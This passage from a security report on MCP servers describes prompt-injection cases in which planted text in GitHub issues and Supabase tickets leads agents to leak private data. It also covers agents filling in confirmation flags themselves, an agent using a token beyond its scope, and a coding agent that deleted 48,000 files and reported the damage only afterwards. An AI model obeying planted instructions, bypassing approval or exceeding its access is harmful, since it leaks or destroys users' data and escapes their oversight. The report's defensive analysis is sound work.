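4. The agent puts what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone can read it.

Invariant Labs ran the attack on demo repositories with Claude 4 Opus, a new model at the time. The agent published details of private repositories, the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The test shows that the attack could work but not how often, and newer models may resist it better. By default, the host, Claude Desktop, asks the user to approve each call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow calls.

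Every tool in this chain worked as GitHub intended. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by changing its server, and recommends controls around the agent, which Invariant sells. Invariant is probably right that no server change would fully solve the problem, but GitHub could still make the attack harder.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and keys. In December, GitHub (2025) announced that its server now removes hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. It also added an optional "lockdown mode", which hides from the model any text in public repositories written by people who lack permission to change the code.

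These changes leave gaps. The August check wouldn't have caught the salary, because a salary isn't a password. Removing hidden text doesn't help if the attacker writes the instructions in plain view. Lockdown mode is better suited to stopping this attack, but users have to switch it on. GitHub's documentation also lists jobs for which users may need to switch it off, such as sorting incoming issues and detecting spam, because these require the agent to read what strangers write.

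Lockdown mode has also had a bug. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026), a server shared by several people used the first user's credentials to check everyone's access. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that the server could then wrongly treat an outsider's text as safe and pass it to the model.

### Asana: data from other companies

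Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a bug could show users data from other companies. The security firm UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers, reports that the bug appears to date from the release, which would mean the exposure lasted about five weeks. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The data included tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files.

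No attacker caused the exposure, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data. The figure of 1,000 is probably closer to the number of customers at risk than to the number whose data leaked, since Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server.

Asana took the server offline on the day it found the bug, fixed the code and brought the server back on 17 June. It required customers to reconnect manually, so that each company could decide whether to use the server again. But Asana couldn't retrieve data that an agent had already read, so it asked customers to look through what they had received and delete anything that belonged to someone else. This is hard to do when agents may have copied the data into summaries and reports.

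Asana's delay in telling customers made this harder. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's public status notices, shows that Asana described the outage as maintenance on 5 June. Asana first mentioned a bug in these notices on 16 June, the day it notified customers. For 12 days after the discovery, a company holding another company's data had no reason to look for it.

### Supabase: a key that bypassed the rules

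Supabase's databases can use row-level security, which are rules about which rows each user may see. For example, a rule can let customers read only their own support tickets. In July 2025, researchers at General Analysis described how an agent could leak data despite these rules. Willison (2025) summarises the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

A developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects to the database with a key that bypasses row-level security. An attacker has filed a ticket containing instructions, and the agent follows them. It reads a private table of access tokens for other services and posts the contents as a reply to the ticket, where the attacker can read them.

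Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) responds that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP and that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security. But it concedes that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. The two accounts are compatible because row-level security was still in force but didn't apply to the key the agent was using.

Supabase also began adding a warning to query results that the model should not follow instructions in the data. It tested the warning on weaker models, which are easier to mislead, and experimented with using AI to detect dangerous text. Supabase concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and that it was safest never to connect an agent to production data.

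Many customers can't easily follow this advice. According to the same post, many people who build software with AI work directly on their live database and have no test copy. In September 2025, Supabase planned a "production mode" to restrict risky functions on live projects, along with access tokens limited to particular tools and data. Progress on the tokens appears to have been slow. In May 2026, Supabase was still telling customers in its documentation to grant every scope if they set up their own OAuth connection, because the server didn't yet support narrower ones.

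### Which failures withholding would have prevented

The cases show three kinds of failure, although the GitHub and Supabase cases each involved both a token with broad access and a bad combination of tools.

| Case | Whose data | Main failure | Would withholding a function have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, May 2025 | Researchers' demo account | Harmful combination of permitted tools | Yes, by withholding tools that write to public repositories |
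| Asana, June 2025 | About 1,000 customers | Bug in separating customers | Only by withholding the reading tools themselves |
| Supabase, July 2025 | Researchers' scenario | Key wider than the task | Partly, by withholding writes, though the agent could still read the secrets |

Asana's bug affected reading tasks and projects, which is much of what people want from the server, so withholding the functions that usually worry vendors, such as deletion, wouldn't have prevented it. Withholding some data, such as uploaded files, would have reduced the damage. Otherwise the remedy is ordinary software testing, for example signing in as one company and checking that no tool returns another company's records.

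In the Supabase case, the agent needed to read tickets, but its key let it read everything. One SQL tool did both the reading and the writing, so Supabase couldn't fix this by removing the tool without also removing the agent's ability to read tickets. A database account with access only to the tickets table would have protected the secrets and still let the agent do its job.

Limiting the agent to one repository would have prevented the demonstrated leak. GitHub could also have prevented it by withholding pull requests and every other way of posting publicly, but that would have inconvenienced users much more, because proposing changes to code is one of the main things people use coding agents for.

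### Exposed servers in 2026

In August 2026, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reported the broadest recent test of live MCP servers, based on four searches of the public internet during July. Padilla, an independent security researcher, confirmed 640 servers, ran a full set of tests on 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report.

Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth. Some of these required another credential, such as an API key, so not all 380 were open to everyone. Only one search counted servers whose tools worked without any credential, and it found 106 out of 464 (about 23%). The tests left out servers that rejected the first contact or returned login errors, so well-protected servers were less likely to be among the 414.

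In a registry census based on published source code, Kraishan found signs of unauthenticated network exposure in 9.57% of the servers scanned. In a hand-checked sample, 71% of these findings were correct, which suggests the true figure is around 7%. The gap between this and Padilla's 23% isn't surprising, since Padilla looked at servers already running on the internet and Kraishan looked at code that people may never have put online.

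Two of the flaws Padilla has disclosed involve tools that only fetch information. A document search tool let callers alter the database query and retrieve far more than a search should return. The maintainer has fixed that flaw. The other tool fetched any web address it received, and Padilla concluded that it could reach an internal service that holds cloud credentials. The evidence was a response that took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, which is suggestive but weaker, because a failed connection can also be slow.

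Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools for running commands on the server's machine without a login. These are the general executors described earlier. The count comes mainly from the tools' names and descriptions, and a single server can offer several, so it doesn't mean that 687 machines were at risk.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later, including only 9 of the 41 with the most severe ratings. Padilla suggests that dangerous servers last longer because people use them for real work, but 41 servers is a small sample for that conclusion.

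One researcher did all the manual checking, and Padilla describes the counts for each type of flaw as estimates. The 640 servers are only about 3% of the more than 21,000 that the scanning company Censys detected in May. Padilla says most people who write MCP servers are individual developers, so the study provides little evidence about the security of established vendors' servers.

Established vendors make similar mistakes. In 2026 dbt Labs, whose software prepares company data for analysis, fixed a flaw in its own MCP server. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55837*, a helper program gave out access tokens without properly checking who was asking, so a malicious website could obtain them through the user's browser. The tokens gave access to the user's projects, jobs and stored secrets, and an attacker could keep renewing them. No one is known to have stolen tokens this way. Removing tools from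 the server wouldn't have helped, because someone with a stolen token can call dbt's platform directly.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

The largest recent incident involving a company's own AI tool is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, but published accounts give little detail about what the tool could do. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's incident report.

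The attackers first infected an engineer's computer in June. Binance replaced it and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's transactions.

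Constantin's article opens by stating that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but its timeline says only that the tool helped them reach two developers' systems and that stolen credentials let them take the money. The article doesn't specify whether the tool ran commands, revealed passwords or did something else. The theft therefore can't show which function Binance should have withheld, but it does show that an intruder on one employee's computer can use an internal tool to reach other employees' systems.

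In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's internal AI tool was the only new element of the attack, since the other steps needed no AI. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* that Binance has rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials. Those steps remove the attackers' access, but a company in this position should also check what its AI tool lets one employee do to a colleague's machine.

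### Read-only by default

In the Supabase scenario, a read-only connection would have blocked the reply that the attacker used to get the data out. Supabase's read-only mode also removes the tools that make changes, but its read-only database account is the more reliable protection because the database rejects any write, however the agent words the query.

A server labeled read-only can also still allow writes. Datadog Security Labs found such a flaw in Anthropic's example server for Postgres, a widely used database, and advised against using it wherever the agent shouldn't be able to write. Anthropic stopped supporting the server in July 2025, but programmers were still downloading it 21,000 times a week.

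Defaults matter because many users never change them. As of July 2026, Supabase recommended read-only mode and a limit to one project, and its dashboard added both to the connection address it gave customers. But the basic address in the setup instructions included neither, so a customer who copied it gave the agent write access to every project in the organisation. A safer design would require customers to add a setting to allow writes.

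These limits are also part of an address stored on the user's computer, so a coding agent that can edit its own configuration could remove them. It could also bypass them by using the token directly, as the PocketOS agent did with Railway's API. A vendor can prevent both by building the limits into the token.

Read-only access doesn't help with a bug like Asana's. Nor does it stop an agent from sending the data out through another company's server.

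### One project per session

Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. After the agent's first call involving a repository, the control software blocks calls that name a different repository or owner. This would have stopped the GitHub attack, because an agent that had read the public issues could no longer open the private repositories. A user who needs two repositories can start two sessions.

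A vendor may not know which calls belong to the same session, but it can issue a token that works for only one repository. Supabase's project setting similarly limits access to one project. It also removes tools such as `list_projects`, so the agent can't use them to find out what other projects exist.

The rule is less useful when the private data and the attacker's text are in the same place. In the Supabase scenario, the tickets and the secret tokens were in one database, so limiting access to one project wouldn't have separated them.

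### Filtering rows and fields

In a case like Supabase's, the vendor or customer can limit the agent's database account by row as well as by table, so the agent can read only the tickets assigned to its user. Planted text might still mislead the agent, but the agent would have less data to leak. Supabase also offers a second server that lets customers connect their own users through the app's existing API, where the usual row rules can apply.

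The same approach can limit the damage from a bug like Asana's. If the database checks which company each request comes from, and a programmer forgets that check in a new MCP server, the request will return an error or an empty result instead of another company's projects.

Vendors can filter fields in the tools themselves. The invoicing service's "search customers" tool could return names and unpaid balances but leave out bank details, which few tasks need. A separate tool could return bank details for one customer at a time, with a limit on the total number of customers.

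Filtering by content, as GitHub does for passwords and keys, is a useful addition, but it catches only data with a recognisable format. Access keys often have a known prefix and length, while salaries and medical diagnoses look like any other text.

### Keeping outsiders' text away from private data

The most direct response to prompt injection is to prevent an agent that reads outsiders' text from also reading private data or sending messages. GitHub's lockdown mode does this by hiding that text from the agent. An agent that has to read strangers' issues instead needs a token that covers only the public repository and perhaps only one tool, for adding labels. Even if misled, it could then do little more than mislabel an issue.

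Supabase recommends a two-model design called CaMeL for companies that run both the AI model and the database. The first model receives the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never reads the untrusted text. The second reads that text and extracts what the task needs, such as a date or an order number, but can't call tools. Instructions planted in the text can still corrupt the extracted information, so a tool might receive the wrong order number, but they can't make the agent call a tool the first model didn't choose.

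A vendor that doesn't control the host can't impose this design, but it can separate its own tools. For example, the invoicing service could move customers' order notes out of "read invoice" into a separate tool. After an agent reads a note, the server could stop that token from searching other customers or sending invoices to anyone except the note's author until the user signs in again. This would block the theft by planted order note described earlier.

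The restriction would sometimes get in the way of legitimate work, such as checking whether several customers had reported the same billing error. The vendor could offer a report for this that counts the complaints without returning their text. But an agent that searched the customer list before reading the note would already hold the other customers' details, so the server should also refuse to return notes to a token that has recently run such a search.

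## Can rate limits and quotas make bulk operations safe?

Quotas can make many bulk operations reasonably safe if they count the records an agent reads, the items it changes or the people it contacts. Most software already has rate limits, but these help much less because they count calls.

### How a rate limit works

One common design is the token bucket, whose tokens count calls and are unrelated to access tokens. Suppose the invoicing service gives each user a bucket of 60 tokens and adds one every second until the bucket is full. Each call uses one token, and the server refuses calls while the bucket is empty. An agent that starts with a full bucket can make 60 calls at once and then one a second, or up to 120 calls in the first minute and 60 in each minute after that.

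Vendors mostly built such limits to protect their servers and other users. In *Rate limits*, the workplace messaging service Slack sorts commands into tiers that allow from about one call a minute to more than 100. An app that exceeds its limit gets an error with the number of seconds to wait. Slack says it wants to stop noisy apps from disrupting people's conversations. Counting calls suits that aim, but the count doesn't reflect how sensitive the data is, so reading a lunch menu counts the same as reading a discussion of layoffs.

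The most that an agent can do wrong under a rate limit is roughly:

Loss ≤ calls per minute × minutes until someone notices × harm per call

Suppose planted text leads an agent to copy customer records. It makes 60 reads a minute, each returning 100 records, and someone stops it after 30 minutes. By then it has copied 60 × 30 × 100 = 180,000 records, plus 6,000 if its bucket was full at the start. A quota of 1,000 records a day would have limited it to 1,000. As with spending limits, the quota should cover any 24-hour period rather than a calendar day.

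A rate limit doesn't help if a single call can delete everything, because even the strictest limit allows one call. The vendor has to limit what each call can do, as with the earlier delete tool that accepts only one customer number. If the vendor separates deletion from other functions, the customer can also leave it out. Salesforce offers one ready-made server that only reads records, another that creates and updates them, and a third that only deletes them.

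### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

A report from September 2026 suggests that a person may have little time to step in. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a Reddit post in which a developer said that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the post, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The report also concerns files on the developer's own computer, not a vendor's service.

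*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Claude deleted 48,000 files. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a second copy of the project. An existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the damage made the project's version history unrecoverable. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

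At the script's average speed, someone who stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost about 4,700 live files. But the agent didn't tell the developer that it had broken something until the script had finished.

A limit on deletions would have helped, but a limit on the agent's tool calls probably would not, because running a script normally takes one call. Vaam's *Rate limits* describes a small vendor's MCP server that allows each user 10 changes a minute and 200 an hour. Under a limit of 10 deletions a minute, the script could have deleted at most 20 files in 103 seconds.

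However, such a low limit would have made the intended job impractical. The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were files in the old copy that the agent was supposed to delete. At 200 an hour, deleting those alone would have taken about 37 hours. For large jobs, it would be better to count the files before deleting any and stop if there are far more than expected. Here, the total was more than seven times the size of the old copy.

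### Better things to count

The invoicing service could replace its single limit on calls with several quotas, each meant to limit one kind of harm. The numbers here are only examples.

| What to count | What a limit on calls misses | Possible quota for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records returned | Searches that each return 100 records | 1,000 different customers a day |
| Items changed | One call that edits the whole price list | 200 items a day |
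| Money moved | One very large refund | $500 in any seven days |
| New outside recipients | One email to an attacker | 5 new addresses a day |

Because the quota counts different customers, an agent doesn't use it up by rereading the same record during a task. The quota on recipients similarly doesn't count ordinary work, such as the 300 invoices a business may send to existing customers on the first of the month. Those are harmless, but a single message to an unfamiliar address could be a theft. Slack generally limits apps to one message a second in each channel, which still allows 1,800 messages in half an hour.

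These quotas work best together. A quota of five new recipients doesn't prevent a theft, because an attacker needs only one, but the quota on records limits how much the message can contain. Sensitive fields need lower quotas, since 1,000 customers' bank details are worth far more to a thief than their names.

The server should also respond differently when an agent uses up a quota than when it is calling too fast. If the error gives only a wait time, a misled agent can resume the next day, and at 1,000 records a day it would have 30,000 after a month. The error should instead state that a person has to raise the quota, and the vendor should notify the account's owner. A monthly quota would limit slow copying that nobody notices.

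### Splitting a job

If the vendor applies a quota to each connection, an agent can get around it by opening more connections. This can happen without bad intent, for example when the agent's host starts ten copies of it to finish a job faster. If the quota is 1,000 records per connection, the ten copies can read 10,000.

Slack fixed a version of this problem for apps. It used to count calls separately for each access token. Under the system introduced in Slack's *Great rate limits* (2018), all of an app's tokens in one workspace (a company's or team's area on Slack) share one allowance, so an app with 11 tokens can make no more calls than an app with one. But a user who connects three different apps may still get three allowances. Vaam avoids this by counting calls per user, so all of a user's connections and API keys share one allowance.

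A limit per user isn't enough when an attack reaches many users. If planted text in a shared document misleads the agents of 50 employees, a quota of 1,000 records each allows 50,000 in total. The vendor therefore also needs a quota for the whole customer, perhaps 5,000. However, agents that use up the shared quota lock out everyone else's. With a personal quota of 1,000, that would take at least five agents.

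Some abuse doesn't involve an existing customer's data. A spammer could open 200 free accounts and send a few messages from each. Vaam also limits each internet address to 120 requests a minute and 3,000 an hour, which makes this harder. But calls from a web-based chatbot usually come from the chatbot company's servers, so a per-address limit may treat thousands of unrelated users as one.

### Slack's limits on reading message history

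On 29 May 2025 Slack, which Salesforce owns, sharply limited how fast some outside apps could read its customers' messages. The limit covers two commands, one for reading a channel's history and one for reading the replies in a thread. It applies to commercial apps that Slack hasn't approved for its Marketplace, the company's reviewed catalogue. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) gives the numbers:

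| App | Requests per minute | Messages per request | Time to read a million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved commercial app | 1 | 15 | About 46 days |
| Customer's own internal app | 50 or more | 1,000 | 20 minutes or less |

Slack limited both the number of requests and the size of each one, which effectively limited how many messages an app can retrieve. Approved apps kept their earlier, higher limits.

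Slack argued that unvetted apps could use the two commands to extract large amounts of sensitive conversation, and that AI was making this riskier. It also argued that bulk copies undermine Slack's access controls, which is a sound point because someone removed from a private channel may still be able to find that channel's messages in another company's copy. Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) adds that the lower limit still leaves developers enough access to build and test an app.

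The change came with new terms that affected even approved apps. According to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025), the terms prohibit bulk exports, lasting copies or indexes of the data, and its use in large language models. AI search companies such as Glean had relied on these indexes to search a customer's documents and messages together. Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025) says Glean told customers that the change would hamper their use of their own data. McLaughlin and Palazzolo reported in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that the block applied even when customers permitted access. Salesforce competes with some of these companies, so security may not have been its only motive.

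Because of the rate limit, Dust, which sells AI agents to businesses, temporarily stopped importing Slack messages for new customers in July 2025 while it sought approval for a Marketplace app. Two months later, Slack mistakenly limited customers' internal apps, which were supposed to be exempt, because of a bug in how it distinguished types of app. The fault lasted about three hours, according to Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025).

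Slack has since exempted older installations from the limit in the current version of its notice. In an earlier version, it planned to extend the limit to them on 2 September 2025, and then postponed this to 3 March 2026.

Slack now steers companies towards live lookups for AI search. Slack (2026) released its MCP server and a search interface for other companies' apps on 17 February. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* bars unapproved commercial apps from the search interface and forbids all apps from storing or copying the results. Glean stopped using Slack's older bulk interface on 3 March 2026 and now fetches messages when a user asks a question, according to Glean's *Upgrade to Slack RTS*. Customers who still need an index of past messages must get a formal exception from Slack, as Glean's *Slack connector changes* explains.

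Live search exposes less data at a time. Slack limits each user to about ten requests a minute through its *assistant.search.context method*. Each request returns up to 20 results, and every further page counts as another request. In the earlier 30-minute attack, an agent could collect about 6,000 results through this interface, instead of 180,000 records. It might get fewer, since Slack also has an unpublished daily limit for each user.

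But Slack's limits on reading whole channels depend mainly on who made the app, which doesn't reliably predict what a misled agent will do. Planted text can mislead an agent in an approved app too, and Slack lets such an agent call the MCP tool for reading a channel at least 50 times a minute. An agent that finds the token of a customer's internal app, as the PocketOS agent found a Railway token, could read 50,000 messages a minute. A daily quota on how many messages each user can read would cover both cases.

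### Exports that a person can stop

Some customers do need all their data at once, for example to change accounting software. The invoicing service could let an agent request a full export without letting it receive the file:

1. The agent calls `request_export`. The server puts the job in a queue and returns a reference number and the date when the file will be ready.
2. The vendor immediately notifies the account's owner and another administrator. The notice names the user and the agent's application, gives the number of records, and includes a link for cancelling the job.
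3. The server waits 24 hours. The owner can log in and release the file sooner.
4. The vendor puts the file on a download page that requires a fresh login, or sends it to a storage location that the owner registered at least a week earlier. The agent can't supply a new destination.

The delay gives the owner a chance to stop an unintended export before any data leaves. Suppose an export saves $20 of work, one request in 1,000 is unintended, and a stolen customer list costs the business $100,000. If the agent gets the file immediately, the expected loss from theft is $100 per export, which leaves a net loss of $80. If the delay lets the owner stop 90% of unintended exports, the expected loss falls to $10, which leaves a net gain of $10.

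The delivery rule matters even more when nobody reads the notice. If a misled agent requested an export on a Friday evening, the job would finish on Saturday, but the file would still go only to the owner. Emailing the file as an attachment would weaken this protection, because many agents can read their user's mailbox. An agent with that access might also delete the notice, so the vendor should notify a second person.

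### The cost to heavy users

A quota of 1,000 records a day would barely affect a plumber with 300 customers, but a wholesaler with 40,000 would need 40 days to check every customer's address. The export doesn't fully solve this, since the wholesaler may want an agent to correct the addresses, not just download them. An accountant who reviews a year's invoices every January has a similar problem, because the agent may run out of quota halfway through.

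The vendor can avoid some of this by calculating totals itself. If the accountant wants total sales by region, a reporting tool can return ten totals instead of 40,000 records and use almost none of the quota. The vendor can also base each quota on the customer's size and past use, but an agent shouldn't be able to raise the quota by gradually reading more.

For the remaining jobs, the owner could use the settings page to raise the quota for one user, one kind of operation and a fixed period, such as 40,000 address changes by Friday. The higher quota should expire automatically, because the owner is unlikely to remember to lower it after the job.

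## Does asking the user to confirm work?

Asking the user to confirm an action catches some mistakes, but too few for a vendor to rely on it for irreversible actions. In many combinations of server and host, the call goes ahead without a confirmation prompt. Users who do see a prompt often approve actions they should refuse, especially after dozens of earlier prompts.

### Where a question can arise

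A confirmation gate holds a call until a person approves it. With MCP, either the host or the server can provide one, but the server's question (an elicitation request) reaches the user only if the host relays it. The server gets no information about whether the host has already prompted the user, so it may repeat a question the user just answered, or skip its own because the developer assumed the host would ask.

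The MCP specification doesn't define what a server should do when the host can't relay its question to the user. The server may carry out the action anyway (failing open) or refuse (failing closed). *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server whose tool for dropping a whole database fails open. By default, the coding assistant Cline and the chat application LibreChat neither relay such questions nor prompt the user before MCP calls, so an agent in either one could drop the database without anyone having a chance to stop it.

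Some developers deliberately leave out the confirmation prompt. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips it by default, and its documentation says this is because MCP clients already gate destructive calls, but in fact many clients don't.

Other servers add an input such as `confirm` to the tool and reject the call unless it is `true`. The model fills in the inputs, so it can set `confirm` to `true` without asking the user. Yao and colleagues asked an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to delete a note through a server with such an input. In 135 of 160 runs, the model set it to `true` on its first call, before the server had requested confirmation. MainWP's confirmation tokens have the same weakness.

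### What servers do

To find out how common real gates are, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, taking the 200 most popular and 800 at random. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, which is a broader definition than the protocol's own destructive annotation. A program picked out likely candidates, and AI models then analyzed the code of 366 tools and classified 269 as destructive.

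| What the server does before a destructive call | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a flag or token that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between the top two rows is much less certain, since the interval for "nothing" runs from 43% to 88%. Two people checked 60 of the classifications and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58. But the program that picked candidates missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories that the researchers reviewed in full, so they corrected the estimates for the kinds of tools it missed.

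Because so few servers ask the user, the researchers also read all 36 repositories in the sample that mention elicitation. They found 168 tools that ask before a destructive action by default. If the host can't relay the question, 38 of these tools refuse to act, 30 go ahead, and 100 accept a flag that the model can set. So 130 of them can run without a person's answer, even though their developers had decided that the action needed a person's approval.

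### What hosts do

Most open-source hosts don't ask the user to confirm either. Yao and colleagues traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in 41 of them and found that 32 have no approval step by default. These are all 16 of the software development kits, which programmers use to build their own agents, and 16 of the 25 applications. Of the other nine applications, seven prompt before ordinary calls, OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the tool's annotations to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code uses an AI model to decide.

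The SDKs leave approval to whoever builds the application, and 12 of the 16 provide an option or a hook for it. That is a reasonable division of labour, but a programmer who follows the basic instructions will get an agent that never asks the user to confirm an action.

Labelling a tool as destructive did not change whether 39 of the 41 hosts asked the user to confirm. The label also doesn't help users judge the prompts they do see. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers knew of no client that showed tool annotations such as this label in its approval prompts.

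*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), a larger study, reports similar results. It used an AI model to classify the code of 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP servers. Only 37.2% have a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. In 77.2%, the user can switch servers or tools on and off beforehand, but a tool that is on then runs without further approval. In 20.0%, the user has neither control, so the model can call any tool. Most of that last group keep logs, which can help explain a deletion afterwards but can't prevent it.

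Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step in the code, while Yao and colleagues checked whether one runs by default. For example, Majeed and colleagues cite the chat application 5ire as one that asks, but Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup, although they may have read a different version. The 37.2% may therefore overstate how many applications ask a new user.

### Servers and hosts together

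A missing approval step in the host or the server matters less if the other has one, so Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. In 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, the call runs without enforced approval. The host asks the user to approve the call in 31.9% of these pairs, and the server gets an answer from the user in 2.9%. Users' protection therefore depends almost entirely on which application they use.

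Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the unapproved share to 47.5%, about what it would be if all seven required review of every destructive call. However, the researchers couldn't read these applications' code, so they classified them from their documentation.

Hands-on tests suggest that documentation can be a poor guide to when agents ask for confirmation. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that needed permission. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. In the Claude chatbot, the researchers chose "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. According to the browser's log, the application had marked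 the call as not requiring approval. A draft is harmless, but a vendor whose tool had that setting would have expected Claude to ask the user first.

The 60.7% figure is good evidence that a vendor can't assume the host will ask the user to confirm, but it doesn't estimate how often real deletions happen without approval. The pair counts give each application equal weight, although one may have a thousand times as many users as another, and they describe default settings, which users and companies can change. The researchers chose popular hosts, not a random sample, and their AI models counted some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

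### Planted text and missing gates

Yao and colleagues then tested the effect of planted text without a gate. The user asked an agent to list some notes and delete a particular one. The returned list contained a planted instruction to delete another note as well. They ran this test 240 times with each of five low-cost models, using four SDKs in their default settings.

Four of the models deleted the extra note in 479 of 960 runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 215 of its 240 runs, while Gemma 4 did so in only 10 runs. The fifth model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. The choice of SDK made little difference. Stronger models might make the call less often, but nothing in these setups would stop it if they did. When the server only labelled its tool as destructive, all 180 attempts succeeded.

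The `confirm` flag stopped some of the attempts. When the planted text didn't mention the flag, models set it themselves and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. When the text did mention it, they deleted the note in 172 of 175. The higher figure is more realistic, because an attacker can usually read a tool's description. DeepSeek resisted because it ignored the planted text. The flag doesn't explain its resistance, since DeepSeek set it unprompted in most of the deletions the user wanted.

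### Which change would close the gap

Yao and colleagues used the same pairs to calculate what would happen if everyone changed one default. The table gives their results for the 25 open-source applications.

| Default | Destructive calls with no approval | Destructive calls the server refuses because it can't ask | Harmless calls that trigger a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
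| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The percentages are shares of tool–application pairs. The last column covers harmless tools that the program had flagged as possibly destructive.

Better support for elicitation would achieve little, because most destructive tools never use it. Prompting for every tool that isn't marked read-only or non-destructive would cut the share of destructive tools that can run without approval to 5.4%, all of them wrongly marked as safe by the server. But users would also be prompted for 82.6% of harmless tools, up from 32.5%, and the extra prompts would make the important ones easier to miss.

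If every server used elicitation to ask the user for confirmation and refused the call when it got none, no destructive call would run unapproved, but 71.0% would end in a refusal. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the refusal would be pointless because the user would have already approved the call in the host, but the server would have no record of the approval.

The researchers suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain a person's approval, so that a server refuses only when nobody has asked for it. This would remove the pointless refusals, but the server would have to rely on the declaration, and the Claude email draft shows that a host with an approval setting doesn't always ask.

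### Testers who approved dangerous commands

Even a perfect confirmation prompt helps only if people read it. The largest test of this so far appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), a post announcing that the company's coding agent would stop asking most users about each action. According to the post, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

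Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, an AI model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six that the reviewer missed, so using both checks would have blocked 943 commands, an improvement of less than one percentage point over the reviewer alone.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

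The test setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work, because they had no code or data of their own to lose and might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and the commands were chosen to look clearly dangerous. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. Agents that don't stop for approval can work for longer, and the same post reports that business customers' developers who use the automatic reviewer complete about 25% more code changes. The 13.6% is therefore better read as a warning about routine prompts than as a measure of how well people can review an action.

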